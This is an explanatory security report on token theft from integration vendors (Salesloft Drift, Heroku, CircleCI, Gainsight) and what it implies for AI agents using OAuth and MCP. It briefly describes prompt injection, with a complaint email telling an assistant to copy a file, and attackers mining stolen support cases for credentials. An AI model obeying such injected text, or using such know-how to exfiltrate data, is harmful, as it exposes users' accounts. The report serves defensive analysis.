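# What breaches of SaaS integrations show about the risks of tool-using AI agents

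## How integrations and AI agents hold access to other systems

Software as a service (SaaS) is business software that its vendor runs and that customers use over the internet. Many companies keep their email, customer records and program code in several such services and give outside applications access to them. For example, a calendar tool reads the mailbox, and a marketing tool updates the customer list. Each application stores an access token, a credential that the service accepts each time in place of a login.

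Since 2022, attackers have repeatedly stolen such tokens from the companies that hold them, or tricked staff into approving hostile applications. AI agents, which are AI models that choose and carry out actions through tools on a user's behalf, get access to mail, files and code in much the same way. The SaaS breaches are therefore evidence about agents too, to the extent that the two kinds of access are alike.

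### A sales chatbot connects to customer records

Suppose a furniture company's website has a sales chatbot, an ordinary program from an outside vendor. To recognise returning customers and log new enquiries, the chatbot needs the company's customer records, which sit in a SaaS product such as Salesforce. Companies used to arrange this by giving the vendor a username and password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind most of what follows, lists the drawbacks. The vendor had to keep the password, typically in readable form. It got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The company could not cut off one application without changing the password, which cut off all the others too, and a break-in at any one application exposed the password and all the data it protected.

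OAuth is the standard by which a user or administrator lets one application act in another without sharing a password. It gives each application a credential of its own. Hardt distinguishes the owner of the data (here the furniture company), the client (the chatbot), the authorization server, which issues tokens, and the resource server, which holds the records. In this example Salesforce runs both servers. The connection then goes like this:

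1. An administrator at the furniture company chooses "connect" in the chatbot's settings, and the vendor sends the administrator's browser to the authorization server.
2. The administrator logs in there with a password and, if the company requires multi-factor authentication, a second proof such as a code from a phone. The vendor sees neither.
3. The authorization server shows a consent screen with the scope of the request, the list of things the token will permit its holder to do: read contacts, say, and create new sales leads. The administrator approves.
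4. The browser returns to the vendor with a code. The vendor's server proves its own identity, hands in the code and receives an access token, usually with a refresh token.
5. The vendor saves both in its token store, next to the tokens of its other customers.
6. The chatbot presents the access token with every request for records. When that token expires, the vendor sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new one.

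Only the first three steps involve a person. After that, the chatbot can keep making requests for months without anyone logging in. It is now a connected app, an outside application approved to act inside the company's account. Its vendor is an integration vendor, a company whose product connects to its customers' other systems and holds tokens for those systems.

Most of these access tokens are bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt (2012) define in a companion standard as tokens that any party in possession of them can use without proving anything further. The resource server cannot tell from the token alone whether a request comes from the vendor or from someone who copied the vendor's token store. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond OAuth* that disclosure of a token is directly a breach of whatever the token permits. A refresh token taken from a vendor's server is slightly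 harder to use, since the vendor normally has to authenticate itself to exchange one. This is a modest obstacle to an intruder already inside the vendor's systems, because the vendor's own secret is likely to be there too. Several proposals would tie tokens to their rightful holder or narrow what they permit.

### What a password reset does to the chatbot

Multi-factor authentication protects the second step above, but a stolen token is used at the sixth, where nobody logs in and so no second factor is requested. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants*, written for the related case of a hostile application that a user has approved, says that password resets and multi-factor authentication are not effective, because the application is external to the organisation and needs no account there. An administrator has to remove the application's grant of access. Microsoft also mentions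 disabling the affected user's sign-in as a short-term measure, and advises against switching off all outside applications, which would stop the attack but also disrupt a good deal of ordinary work.

Whether a password change ends a grant depends on the platform, and at Microsoft it also depends on the type of application and which administrative page is used. The revocation table in Microsoft's *refresh tokens* separates applications that can keep a secret, such as those on a vendor's server, from those that cannot, such as an app on a phone. If a user signed in to the phone app with a password and then changes that password, the app's token stops working, but the server-side application's token keeps working. The server-side token also keeps working if an administrator resets the password through the Azure portal, but not if the administrator uses the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center.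 An incident responder who resets a password may therefore be wrong to assume that outside access has ended.

Google made the opposite choice for email. Under Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing a password cancels the access and refresh tokens of applications that read the user's mail. Exceptions include programs built on Apps Script, Google's scripting service. Mail sessions that are already open can also continue until the access token expires, usually within an hour.

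A grant can last a very long time if nobody intervenes. Microsoft's refresh tokens expire after 90 days by default (24 hours for applications that run entirely in a browser page), but each use brings a new token without revoking the old one. According to an older version of Salesforce's developer documentation, a connected app's grant was valid until revoked by default. But Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* recommends that refresh tokens expire within 90 days and access tokens within 15 minutes. It also explains how to apply these limits to Salesforce's own command-line application, whose tokens never expire unless an administrator changes the setting.

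Salesforce has since tightened the rules for its partners. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* set a deadline of 11 May 2026 for any partner application in use at more than two customers. The partner must accept a new refresh token at each use, with the old one cancelled, and a 30-day limit on idle tokens, and must list the network addresses from which it will send refresh requests. The idle limit starts again with each use, so a chatbot that works every day keeps its access as long as before. (Since spring 2026 Salesforce has also replaced new connected apps with what it calls External Client Apps. They use the same OAuth tokens, and "connected app" covers both here.)

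### An assistant connects to mail, files and code

An engineer at the same furniture company sets up an AI assistant and asks it to find the customer complaints about the delivery page and fix the fault they describe. The assistant needs access to the engineer's mail, the shared files and the code repository. It reaches each through a tool server, which is a program that offers tools or data to an agent. Tool servers commonly do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

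In the architecture that the Model Context Protocol project describes, the host is the application the engineer uses. It runs the AI model's side of the conversation, asks the engineer for consent and opens a separate client for each tool server. A tool server may run on the engineer's own computer or as a remote service. By design, it should not have access to the whole conversation or to the other servers, so only the host handles mail, files and code together.

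This is now a common way to build agents. In July 2026, the project's announcement of its latest version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported a fourfold rise during the year. Downloads are a poor measure of users because automated builds fetch the same kit many times, but use is clearly growing.

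OAuth treats an agent as another client. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, starts from this premise. An agent that asks an outside service for data is in the same position as the chatbot was. The engineer logs in to each service and approves a consent screen, and somebody stores the resulting tokens. Often, though, the assistant authenticates to a tool server, which must then authenticate to the mail or code service behind it. South found that MCP had not fully standardised this second login, which often relied on custom arrangements. A company that wants to know who holds credentials for its code may therefore have to ask both the maker of the assistant and the operator of the tool server.

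Many agents lack even the protections of OAuth. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the identity company Okta, examined the published plugins that connect outside security products to Microsoft's Security Copilot. Three quarters supported API keys, which are typically long-lived secrets that an administrator creates by hand. A fifth supported plain usernames and passwords, and 5% supported OAuth. Microsoft stored the credentials on its own servers, but for tool servers on a user's machine, the researchers found the secrets in configuration files that any other user of that computer could read.

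A later survey suggests that practice remains uneven. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers just under 8,000 live servers, of which 40.55% required no credential, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used fixed tokens or keys. Some of the open servers may offer only public information, so the first figure is not a count of exposed accounts. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared API keys. As with shared passwords, a company cannot revoke a shared key for one agent without cutting off the others that use it.

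Agents' scopes tend to be broad. Winterford and colleagues found that the remote tool servers they assessed gave an agent the same access as the user who authorised it. With the server from the software company Atlassian, an administrator could not let agents edit wiki pages without also letting them into the ticket system. The protocol is partly responsible. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a client that gets no guidance on scope from a server requests every scope the server lists, because a general-purpose client rarely knows enough about a service to choose among them. The same guidance warns that broad tokens do more harm if stolen and are harder to revoke, since revoking one interrupts everything that depends on it.

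Like the chatbot, the assistant relies on stored tokens, broad scopes and an intermediary vendor. But the chatbot's vendor wrote its requests in advance, such as looking up a contact or creating a lead, while the assistant composes its requests as it works, based on an instruction in ordinary language and whatever it has read so far. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential can identify an agent but can't establish what it will do.

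Scopes are poorly suited to agents. Sharma and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, and if the user agrees, the permission covers any amount to any recipient. An overly broad scope for the chatbot matters mainly once somebody steals the token or takes over the program, but for an agent it matters even in normal use, because the token permits a transfer the agent makes by mistake as well as the one the user wanted.

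The assistant also reads text written by strangers. One of the complaints in the engineer's mailbox could contain a sentence telling the assistant to copy a file somewhere. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a token. It may also be impossible to tell from the service's logs what happened, since, as South notes, services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's own.

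Some products ask the engineer to approve each action. South expects this to fail as agents multiply, because users will face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex.

### Threat models, time and reach

A threat model describes who attacks, what they start with, what they can reach and what would stop them. An intruder at the chatbot vendor starts with a foothold in the vendor's systems and can reach the records of every customer whose tokens the vendor stores. If those tokens worked only from the vendor's own machines, the intruder could not use stolen copies elsewhere. The stranger who writes to the engineer starts with an email address and can reach, at most, whatever the assistant can. Tying tokens to the right machine would not help here, because the harmful request comes from that machine. The publisher of a hostile application needs someone to consent to it, so limits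 on who may approve applications become relevant.

Sharma and colleagues give an example of a written threat model for an agent. They treat the agent as untrusted, because malware or text it reads may have taken it over. They allow that a service may feed it misleading text, but assume that a bank does not misstate the balances of its own accounts. They state that their defence works only if, among other conditions, the user carefully reviews every task before submitting it. This is a lot to ask of a user, but stating the assumption lets readers dispute it.

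Dwell time is how long an attacker has access before it is removed, but reports use the term for at least four different intervals, so comparing it across breaches also requires care. The division of dwell time below, and the division of reach that follows it, are this report's own.

| Interval | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold at the vendor | the attacker first enters the vendor's systems | the vendor shuts the attacker out |
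| Misuse of tokens | the attacker first uses a stolen token in a customer's account | the attacker last does so |
| Time to revocation | the attacker first uses a stolen token | the stolen tokens stop working |
| Time until the customer is told | the attacker first uses a stolen token | the customer receives a warning |

An invented case shows how much these periods can differ. An attacker enters the chatbot vendor's systems on 1 March, uses the tokens from 10 to 14 June and then stops. On 20 June the vendor discovers the intrusion, shuts the attacker out and has the tokens revoked, and on 1 July it warns the furniture company. The attacker had a foothold for 111 days and misused the tokens for four. Revocation came ten days after the misuse began, and the warning came after 21. Any of these figures could appear in a headline as the dwell time. Revocation may also not take full effect at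 once. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, notes that Microsoft 365 access tokens already issued cannot be revoked and remain valid until they expire, by default after an hour.

The blast radius of a compromise is everything that it lets an attacker reach. It has four parts:

- **Customers in the token store.** A chatbot vendor with 400 customers may hold 400 sets of tokens. An organisation whose data an attacker reaches this way is a downstream customer.
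- **Systems each token opens.** This can be more than one. Microsoft ties a refresh token to a user and an application but not to a particular service, so the application can use it to get access tokens for every service where it has permission.
- **Actions the scope permits.** A token that can only read contacts leaks data, while one that can also change records or send mail lets a thief do further damage in the customer's name.
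- **Further credentials in the data.** Staff paste passwords and keys into support tickets and notes. Each one an attacker finds may open a system that the original token never touched, and revoking the token does not close it.

The first three roughly multiply, while the fourth can start a new compromise with its own blast radius. For the engineer's assistant, how much access a thief gets depends on where the tokens are stored. A thief who copies the configuration file from the engineer's computer gets one person's access to mail, files and code. If the assistant's maker stores the tokens centrally, a thief who breaks into that store could get access to the same three systems for every user whose tokens are in it.

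## The Salesloft Drift breach of 2025, as its investigators and victims reported it

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to answer visitors' questions and pass likely buyers to the sales team. Its owner, the sales-software company Salesloft, advertises more than 5,000 customers, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Like the furniture company's chatbot, Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts and for other services. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen copies of those tokens to take data from hundreds of organisations.

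The Drift breach is the best-documented theft from an integration vendor, partly because many of the victims were security companies that published what they found. Less is public about what happened inside Salesloft, and most of that comes from notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* (Salesloft announced a merger with Clari, another software company, that month). Some of the notices summarise an investigation by Mandiant, the incident-response firm that Salesloft hired. Mandiant belongs to Google, whose threat researchers also investigated the theft.

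### From Salesloft's code to its customers' tokens

In an update on 6 September 2025, Salesloft gave the sequence of events that Mandiant had established so far. From March through June, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, an online service where the company kept program code. The attacker downloaded content from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that run on GitHub. During the same months, the attacker explored the systems behind the Salesloft and Drift products, though Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance on the Salesloft side. The attacker then got into Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and obtained the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

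Mandiant finished its investigation on 30 September. In its summary of the results, Salesloft dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, or 167 days. It also said that the attacker used Salesloft's personal access tokens for GitHub, which are credentials that let a program act as a particular user. The attacker searched for more secrets and took code and secrets stored in environment variables, the settings that a server passes to its programs. Stored credentials therefore played a part in the intrusion at Salesloft as well as in the later thefts from customers.

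Salesloft has not said when the attacker stole the customers' tokens. The attacker could have held working tokens for weeks before using them in August, or collected them only days earlier. The 167-day period ends on 5 September, when Salesloft took Drift offline. That was 18 days after the last known theft of customer data, and Salesloft's summary includes no particular event in between. The 167 days therefore cover suspicious activity connected with the vendor, not the length of time the attacker could read any customer's records.

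### Data theft from 8 to 18 August

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), is the main account of the thefts. They found that the attacker used the stolen tokens in Salesforce accounts from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine, and the investigators found no flaw in its core platform.

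The attacker counted the records of each type in an account, such as customer companies, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and exported large volumes of them. Larsen told Cybersecurity Dive that the attacker used a software tool to automate the theft, which helps explain how the attacker breached so many accounts within ten days. The attacker also deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still look for evidence of what was taken.

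On 20 August, two days after the last known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for the Drift application. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) confirms that this ended the attacker's access to Salesforce through the application. UNC6395 is Google's label for the Drift attacker.

In its first notice, Salesloft said it had detected "a security issue" and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. As Krebs on Security pointed out, the notice gave no sign that anyone had already stolen the tokens. An administrator could follow the instructions and have no reason to check for stolen data.

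The notice also said that the issue did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesloft repeated this on 26 August, when it first described the theft, but two days later Google's investigators showed that it was wrong. The attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which works with users' mailboxes, and on 9 August had used them to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues called "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to mailboxes connected to Drift, not to others at the same company.

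Google now advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* counted 58 outside products in Drift's integration guide, and Krebs on Security named Slack, Microsoft Azure, Amazon's S3 storage and OpenAI among the services for which the attacker had stolen tokens. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop there was evidence of other affected platforms but did not name them. For most of the 58 products, the public record shows a risk of misuse but no confirmed case.

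A company that relied on Salesloft's first, narrower statement might not have checked its email for exposure. At the software company Elastic, the Salesforce environment was untouched, but the Drift Email integration had exposed one mailbox. Elastic had received no notification that it was affected and found the exposure through its own checks.

CyberScoop also reported that one victim may have been a former Drift customer, though Mandiant had not yet confirmed this. It would not be surprising, because a grant can last a long time.

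Salesloft cancelled the affected OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services. But it could not revoke the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other products, so those customers had to revoke each key in the product concerned. Salesforce meanwhile disabled its connections to all Salesloft products as a precaution. It restored the connection to the main Salesloft platform on 7 September, and Drift came back online on 16 September.

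### Cloudflare's support cases

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, used Drift on its own site and handled customer support in Salesforce. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the attacker's visits from its logs, with some events timed to the second.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 August | The attacker tests a Cloudflare API token of unknown origin, which turns out to be invalid. |
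| 12 August | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account for the first time, with a stolen Drift credential, and lists the kinds of data there. |
| 13 August | The attacker studies the structure of the support cases and retrieves some case data. |
| 14 August | Over about eleven hours, the attacker counts customer accounts, contacts and users, examines how support staff handle cases, and checks how many requests Salesforce allows. |
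| 16 August | After a gap of about two days, the attacker returns and counts the support cases. |
| 17 August | The attacker exports the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deletes the export job. |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce. Cloudflare does not yet know that this concerns it. |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare. |
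| 25 August | Cloudflare widens its response, disables the Drift account and removes all Salesloft software. |
| 26–29 August | Cloudflare begins reconnecting its other integrations with new credentials and continues to search the stolen text for tokens. |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies the affected customers. |

The attacker spent nearly all their time in the account finding out what data it held and how much they could take. Cloudflare believes the attacker checked Salesforce's limits to stay within them and avoid detection. The main export was so short that someone alerted when it began would have had little chance to stop it. Cloudflare would have had more time to respond to the unusual activity of the previous days, but it didn't yet know that anything was wrong.

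The export contained subject lines, the text of correspondence and customers' contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare found no compromise of its own services or infrastructure. The attacker had deleted the export job, the main evidence, but enough remained in other logs to reconstruct the theft.

Cloudflare heard about the breach 11 days after the first login and six days after the export. Its customers heard 16 days after the export. Some of these customers' credentials were in the stolen text, though many of the customers may never have used Drift or dealt with Salesloft.

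### Why the attacker wanted support tickets

Cloudflare does not ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but customers sometimes do when something isn't working. They may paste a log to show an error, or include the key they are using so that an engineer can see what is wrong. A case's free-text fields accept anything typed into them, and Salesforce stores it with the case. Staff also use cases to discuss problems among themselves.

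After the breach, Cloudflare built tools to search the stolen text for anything that looked like one of its own credentials. It found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, saw no suspicious activity connected with them, and replaced them all. That count excludes passwords or keys for other companies' services, which may also have been in the text, so Cloudflare told customers to treat anything they had shared through the support system as compromised.

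Google's investigators, Larsen and colleagues, judged that the attacker mainly wanted these credentials, because after exporting the data the attacker searched it for secrets that might open victims' other systems. The targets included AWS access keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store large amounts of data. Salesloft reached the same conclusion about the attacker's aim, and reported that the attacker had also searched for secrets in Salesforce support cases. A Google Cloud spokesperson told the Atlanta newspaper AJC, in *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025), that the stolen data certainly contained victims' secrets.

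Cloudflare reported that the attacker tried out a Cloudflare token on 9 August, three days before the first login to the company's Salesforce account. The token might have come from another Drift customer's data, but Cloudflare could not establish its origin.

The evidence that the attacker searched for credentials is strong, but the purpose is less clear. CyberScoop reported in August that Google regarded the attacker as financially motivated. In early September the Google Cloud spokesperson said Google could not be sure whether the motive was money or espionage, or which country the attacker came from. A week later the FBI listed the Drift attacker under data theft and extortion, but the extortion emails it described had gone to victims of a separate campaign. A thief can also both threaten to publish stolen business records and use the credentials found in them.

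The amount of data useful to the attackers probably varied considerably between victims. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) reported that the exposed data was mostly business contacts, internal sales information and basic case data. The security company was contacting a limited number of customers who might have had more sensitive data exposed. Zscaler, another security company, listed names, job titles, phone numbers, product licences and some text from support cases. The same token theft could thus expose mostly contact details at one company and working keys at another, depending on what people had written in their support tickets.

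One later breach may show what such keys could do. In March 2026 Telus Digital, a Canadian company that runs call centres and other services for large businesses, confirmed that hackers had broken in. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the extortion group ShinyHunters said that it had found Telus's Google Cloud credentials in the data from the Drift breach. Telus confirmed the breach but not this explanation of it. If the group was telling the truth, the stolen text led to a new compromise months after Salesloft had revoked the Drift tokens. (A similar question arises for Gainsight, another integration vendor that suffered a breach later in 2025.)

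### How many victims, and whose work it was

The best-known estimate of the breach's size is 700 organisations. In August, Larsen told Cybersecurity Dive that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". By September, The Record's *Salesloft* used stronger wording, citing Larsen as saying that Google was aware of at least 700 victims. But at about the same time, a Google Cloud spokesperson told AJC only that the attacker had stolen data from "hundreds of victims".

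An organisation can be potentially affected without losing any data. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* describes attempts to use a stolen Drift token to access Okta's own Salesforce account. The attempts failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. It is therefore safer to say that "hundreds" of organisations lost data and to treat 700 as an estimate of those at risk.

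Salesloft did not publish how many companies were affected. SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack* named 21, about two-thirds of them in security. Security companies are more likely than most to notice a breach of this kind, and their customers expect them to report it, so the named companies are probably not typical of the other affected companies.

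The attackers claimed larger numbers, more than 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, according to *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025). No investigator has confirmed this claim. Even if it is accurate, it does not mean that the breach affected 1.5 billion people, because a record may be a contact, a sales opportunity or a support ticket, and one person may appear in many records.

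The people making such claims also may not have carried out the theft. In late August, people on a Telegram channel whose name combined those of ShinyHunters and two other groups repeatedly claimed credit without offering proof. Larsen told Krebs on Security that the channel's most active members seemed to know only what was already public, and that no compelling evidence linked the theft to ShinyHunters or any other known group.

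According to ITPro's *The Salesloft hackers claim they have 1.5 billion compromised Salesforce records*, the people claiming responsibility later gave the news site BleepingComputer a list of source-code folders from Salesloft's GitHub repository. The list makes their involvement more plausible, but it does not support the number of records they claim.

Some press reports also confused two campaigns. ITPro listed Google among the companies that had confirmed incidents linked to the Drift attacks, but Google says it was never a Drift customer. On 5 August, it had disclosed a separate theft from one of its Salesforce accounts. The attackers in that campaign phoned employees and persuaded them to connect a malicious application, so they did not need to steal anything from a vendor.

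### What Salesloft has not explained

Salesloft has never said publicly how the attacker first got into its GitHub account. The company reported in its final summary that the attacker used personal access tokens there, but not how the attacker obtained them. They could have come from an employee's computer, for example, or from a breach at another company, and each would call for a different precaution.

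CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had also not said how the attacker then reached Drift's AWS environment or why the OAuth tokens were there. Salesloft's later summary did not answer either question. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CyberScoop that Salesloft was still holding information back. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace approved of the steps Salesloft had taken to contain the breach, but also noted that Salesloft had not said how the attacker got in.

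The attackers and Mandiant gave different accounts of where the tokens were found. According to ITPro, the attackers told BleepingComputer that they found tokens for Drift and Drift Email by searching Salesloft's source code. Mandiant found that the attacker obtained customers' tokens after entering Drift's AWS environment. Mandiant's version deserves more weight because it had access to Salesloft's systems, although Salesloft has published only a summary of Mandiant's work.

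Salesloft's repairs suggest what it considered weak. The company replaced secrets found in its code, stopped using personal access tokens to access GitHub, improved its logging and reduced staff privileges. But companies often make general improvements after a breach, so these repairs don't show which weakness the attacker used. Other integration vendors can learn from these notices that they need to protect both their code and their customers' tokens, but not which missing safeguard let the attacker get from Salesloft's code to its customers' tokens.

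### The role of AI in the breach

The attacker took the tokens from storage and used them directly with Salesforce and Google, without going through Drift's chatbot. No published account shows anyone manipulating Drift's model. Salesloft marketed Drift as an AI chat agent, and many headlines called the incident a breach of an AI company, but an ordinary program with the same integrations and token store would have exposed its customers in the same way.

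The breach is good evidence of the danger of keeping many customers' tokens in one place, which the makers of AI agents may also do, but not of the risks of prompt injection or how an agent behaves when someone tries to mislead it.

Salesloft also sold what it called AI agents, which researched potential buyers and personalised emails. Asked whether these agents would keep working while Salesforce was disconnected, Salesloft told customers that they were "not impacted" and could continue with data copied earlier. This answer was not a separate security finding about the agents.

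The attacker, however, may have used AI. In its annual threat report, Cloudflare (2026) wrote that the attacker, whom it calls GRUB1, had used generative AI to navigate unfamiliar business software. According to Cloudflare, the attacker used it to identify which database tables held the most valuable information just before breaking into live accounts. Cloudflare did not explain in the report how it had observed this, and the other investigators' accounts do not mention it.

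In September 2025, Cloudflare described the breach as a sophisticated attack by an advanced threat actor. But six months later, it cited the same campaign as proof that "unsophisticated, individual actors" could carry out breaches with serious consequences, using AI to make up for what they did not know about products such as Salesforce.

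## Other thefts from integration vendors, from Heroku to Klue

Attackers had stolen customers' tokens from integration vendors at least twice before the Drift breach, in 2022, and stolen tokens also led to later breaches at customers of Gainsight in November 2025 and Klue in June 2026. The vendors sold different products, so whatever their breaches have in common probably comes from how integrations work rather than from mistakes peculiar to Salesloft.

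### Tokens for program code: Heroku, Travis CI and CircleCI

Heroku, which belongs to Salesforce, runs customers' programs on its servers, and Travis CI tests new code automatically. Both held OAuth tokens so that they could read the code customers kept on GitHub. According to Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review* (2022), an intruder got into one of its databases on 7 April 2022 and downloaded the customers' GitHub tokens. The intruder used a token for a machine account, an account for programs instead of people, and had obtained it from an archived repository of Heroku's code. Heroku believed that the intruder had reached that repository through another company's integration, but could not determine which one.

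The attacker used the tokens selectively. According to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), for most affected users the attacker only listed the organisations they belonged to. The attacker then picked targets from the lists, looked through their private repositories and copied some. GitHub found that dozens of organisations had lost private code this way, though the tokens, which had been issued to Heroku and Travis CI, gave access to many more.

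One victim was npm, a GitHub-owned registry from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. Its private repositories contained a key to its AWS storage, and GitHub discovered the whole campaign on 12 April because somebody used that key. Three days later GitHub wrongly judged that the attacker had not obtained any user account data. Six weeks after the first alert, GitHub's *npm security update* (2022) reported the theft of about 100,000 usernames, email addresses and scrambled passwords from a 2015 archive, along with private packages from two organisations. GitHub checked every version of every package and was confident that the attacker had not altered any. An altered package could have carried the attacker's code to everyone who installed it, so a token for reading code could have led to much wider harm.

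Heroku notified customers on 15 April and revoked the integration's tokens. On 16 May it discovered that the intruder had also copied a second database on the day of the token theft. This database held settings for customers' test systems, and developers often keep passwords and keys in such settings. Heroku told the affected customers on 18 May, almost six weeks after the theft.

CircleCI, another company that builds and tests customers' software, suffered a similar theft in December 2022. CircleCI (2023) traced the breach to malware on an engineer's laptop, which the company's antivirus software had missed. The malware copied a login session that had already passed the second-factor check, so the attacker could act as the engineer from another computer. The engineer's job included generating access tokens for CircleCI's live systems. On 22 December, six days after the infection, the attacker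 used that ability to take customers' tokens, keys and settings.

CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the attacker took the encryption keys from a running program. An integration vendor has to decrypt its customers' tokens to use them, so encryption gives limited protection against an intruder who can access the program that decrypts them.

CircleCI learned of the problem from a customer, which reported suspicious use of its GitHub token on 29 December. CircleCI began replacing all its customers' GitHub tokens on 31 December. The work took until 7 January, partly because GitHub limits how fast a company can make such requests. CircleCI told customers about the breach on 4 January and advised them to replace every secret they had stored with it. When it published its report, fewer than five customers had reported intrusions into their other systems. The true number may be higher, because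 CircleCI could not see how keys to other systems were used.

### Gainsight and the old tokens

Gainsight sells software that companies use to keep track of their own customers, and it draws on their Salesforce records. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce saw requests that carried tokens issued to Gainsight's connected app but did not come from Gainsight's network addresses. It alerted Gainsight. It also revoked all active access and refresh tokens for the company's applications and temporarily removed them from its marketplace, as TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025) reported. (Gainsight's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2025) dates the alert to 21 November, but by then Gainsight had already hired Mandiant.)

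The fullest account of the tokens is *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, by Gainsight's chief technology officer, Prem Parameswaran. On 20 November 2025, Mandiant received an email from people who said they were the attackers. They attached a file of 285 Salesforce tokens for the Gainsight integration, the oldest from October 2017 and the newest from August 2023. According to Parameswaran, the attackers had tested about 250 tokens on 22 October to see which still worked, and used the working ones from 16 to 19 November.

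Salesforce's dates imply a longer period of misuse. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, wrote that Salesforce had confirmed unauthorised access to sensitive customer data between 23 October and 19 November. No public account establishes what the attackers did between the October test and mid-November, so the misuse could have lasted either four days or four weeks.

#### More than 200 customers, or a handful

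Estimates of the number of victims also differed. Google said it knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances (an instance is one customer's installation), according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms' Salesforce instances* (2025). A few days later, Gainsight's chief executive, Chuck Ganapathi, wrote in *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025) that the company knew of "only a handful of customers who had their data affected".

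Both statements can be true. In *Gainsight CEO downplays impact of attack that spread to Salesforce environments*, a Gainsight spokesperson told CyberScoop that customers with compromised tokens were a different group from those whose data was known to be affected. Google's figure is of the same order as the number of tokens in the attackers' file, so it may mostly count customers whose tokens were stolen. Salesforce first identified three affected customers and later found more, but neither Salesforce nor Gainsight gave a total.

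It is also unclear how many of the tokens still worked. Parameswaran reported that by late November only about 23% of the 285, or roughly 65, remained in Gainsight's systems, because customers had replaced the others over the years. If Salesforce cancelled each old token when it was replaced, the attackers could have entered far fewer than 200 accounts. But a platform may leave an old token working after it issues a new one, and Gainsight did not say how many passed the October test.

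The largest figure came from ShinyHunters, which claimed responsibility for the Gainsight thefts and said, in a statement quoted by TechRepublic, that the Salesloft and Gainsight campaigns together would affect "almost 1000 organisations". No investigator has confirmed that number. The group's claim of responsibility has better support. Austin Larsen, the Google investigator who had worked on the Drift breach, said his team had seen attackers linked to ShinyHunters compromising tokens from outside applications to get into Salesforce accounts.

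#### Did the Drift breach lead to this one?

SiliconANGLE also repeated a report that Gainsight had itself been compromised in the Salesloft breach. This is plausible because the Drift attacker searched for credentials. If the report is correct, the theft of one vendor's tokens led directly to the theft of another's.

The evidence that an intruder copied Gainsight's token store in August 2025 is weak. A copy made then would have included tokens issued in 2024 and 2025, but the file contained none. Parameswaran wrote that the complete set had existed in Gainsight's systems only around August 2023, two years before the Drift thefts. Gainsight's logs go back one year, which includes August 2025, and Mandiant found nothing in them to explain how the tokens got out.

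This argument has limits. The file came from the attackers, who may have sent only some of what they had (although its size is close to the number of tokens they tested in October). Someone with the Drift data could also have found an old copy of the list in an email or a support case. The detailed analysis of the tokens' ages comes from Gainsight's own officer. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* (2025) reports only that Mandiant found no evidence of an active intruder in the logs, and lists the security improvements Mandiant had verified.

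Some evidence suggests that the same people, or people with the same tools, took part in both campaigns. FINRA noted that a program involved in the Gainsight thefts identified itself in a way investigators had also seen in the Drift campaign. But this does not show that data from the first breach made the second possible. Gainsight says it cannot tell whether the tokens came from its own systems or from an outside one, and it chose to act as though they had come from its own.

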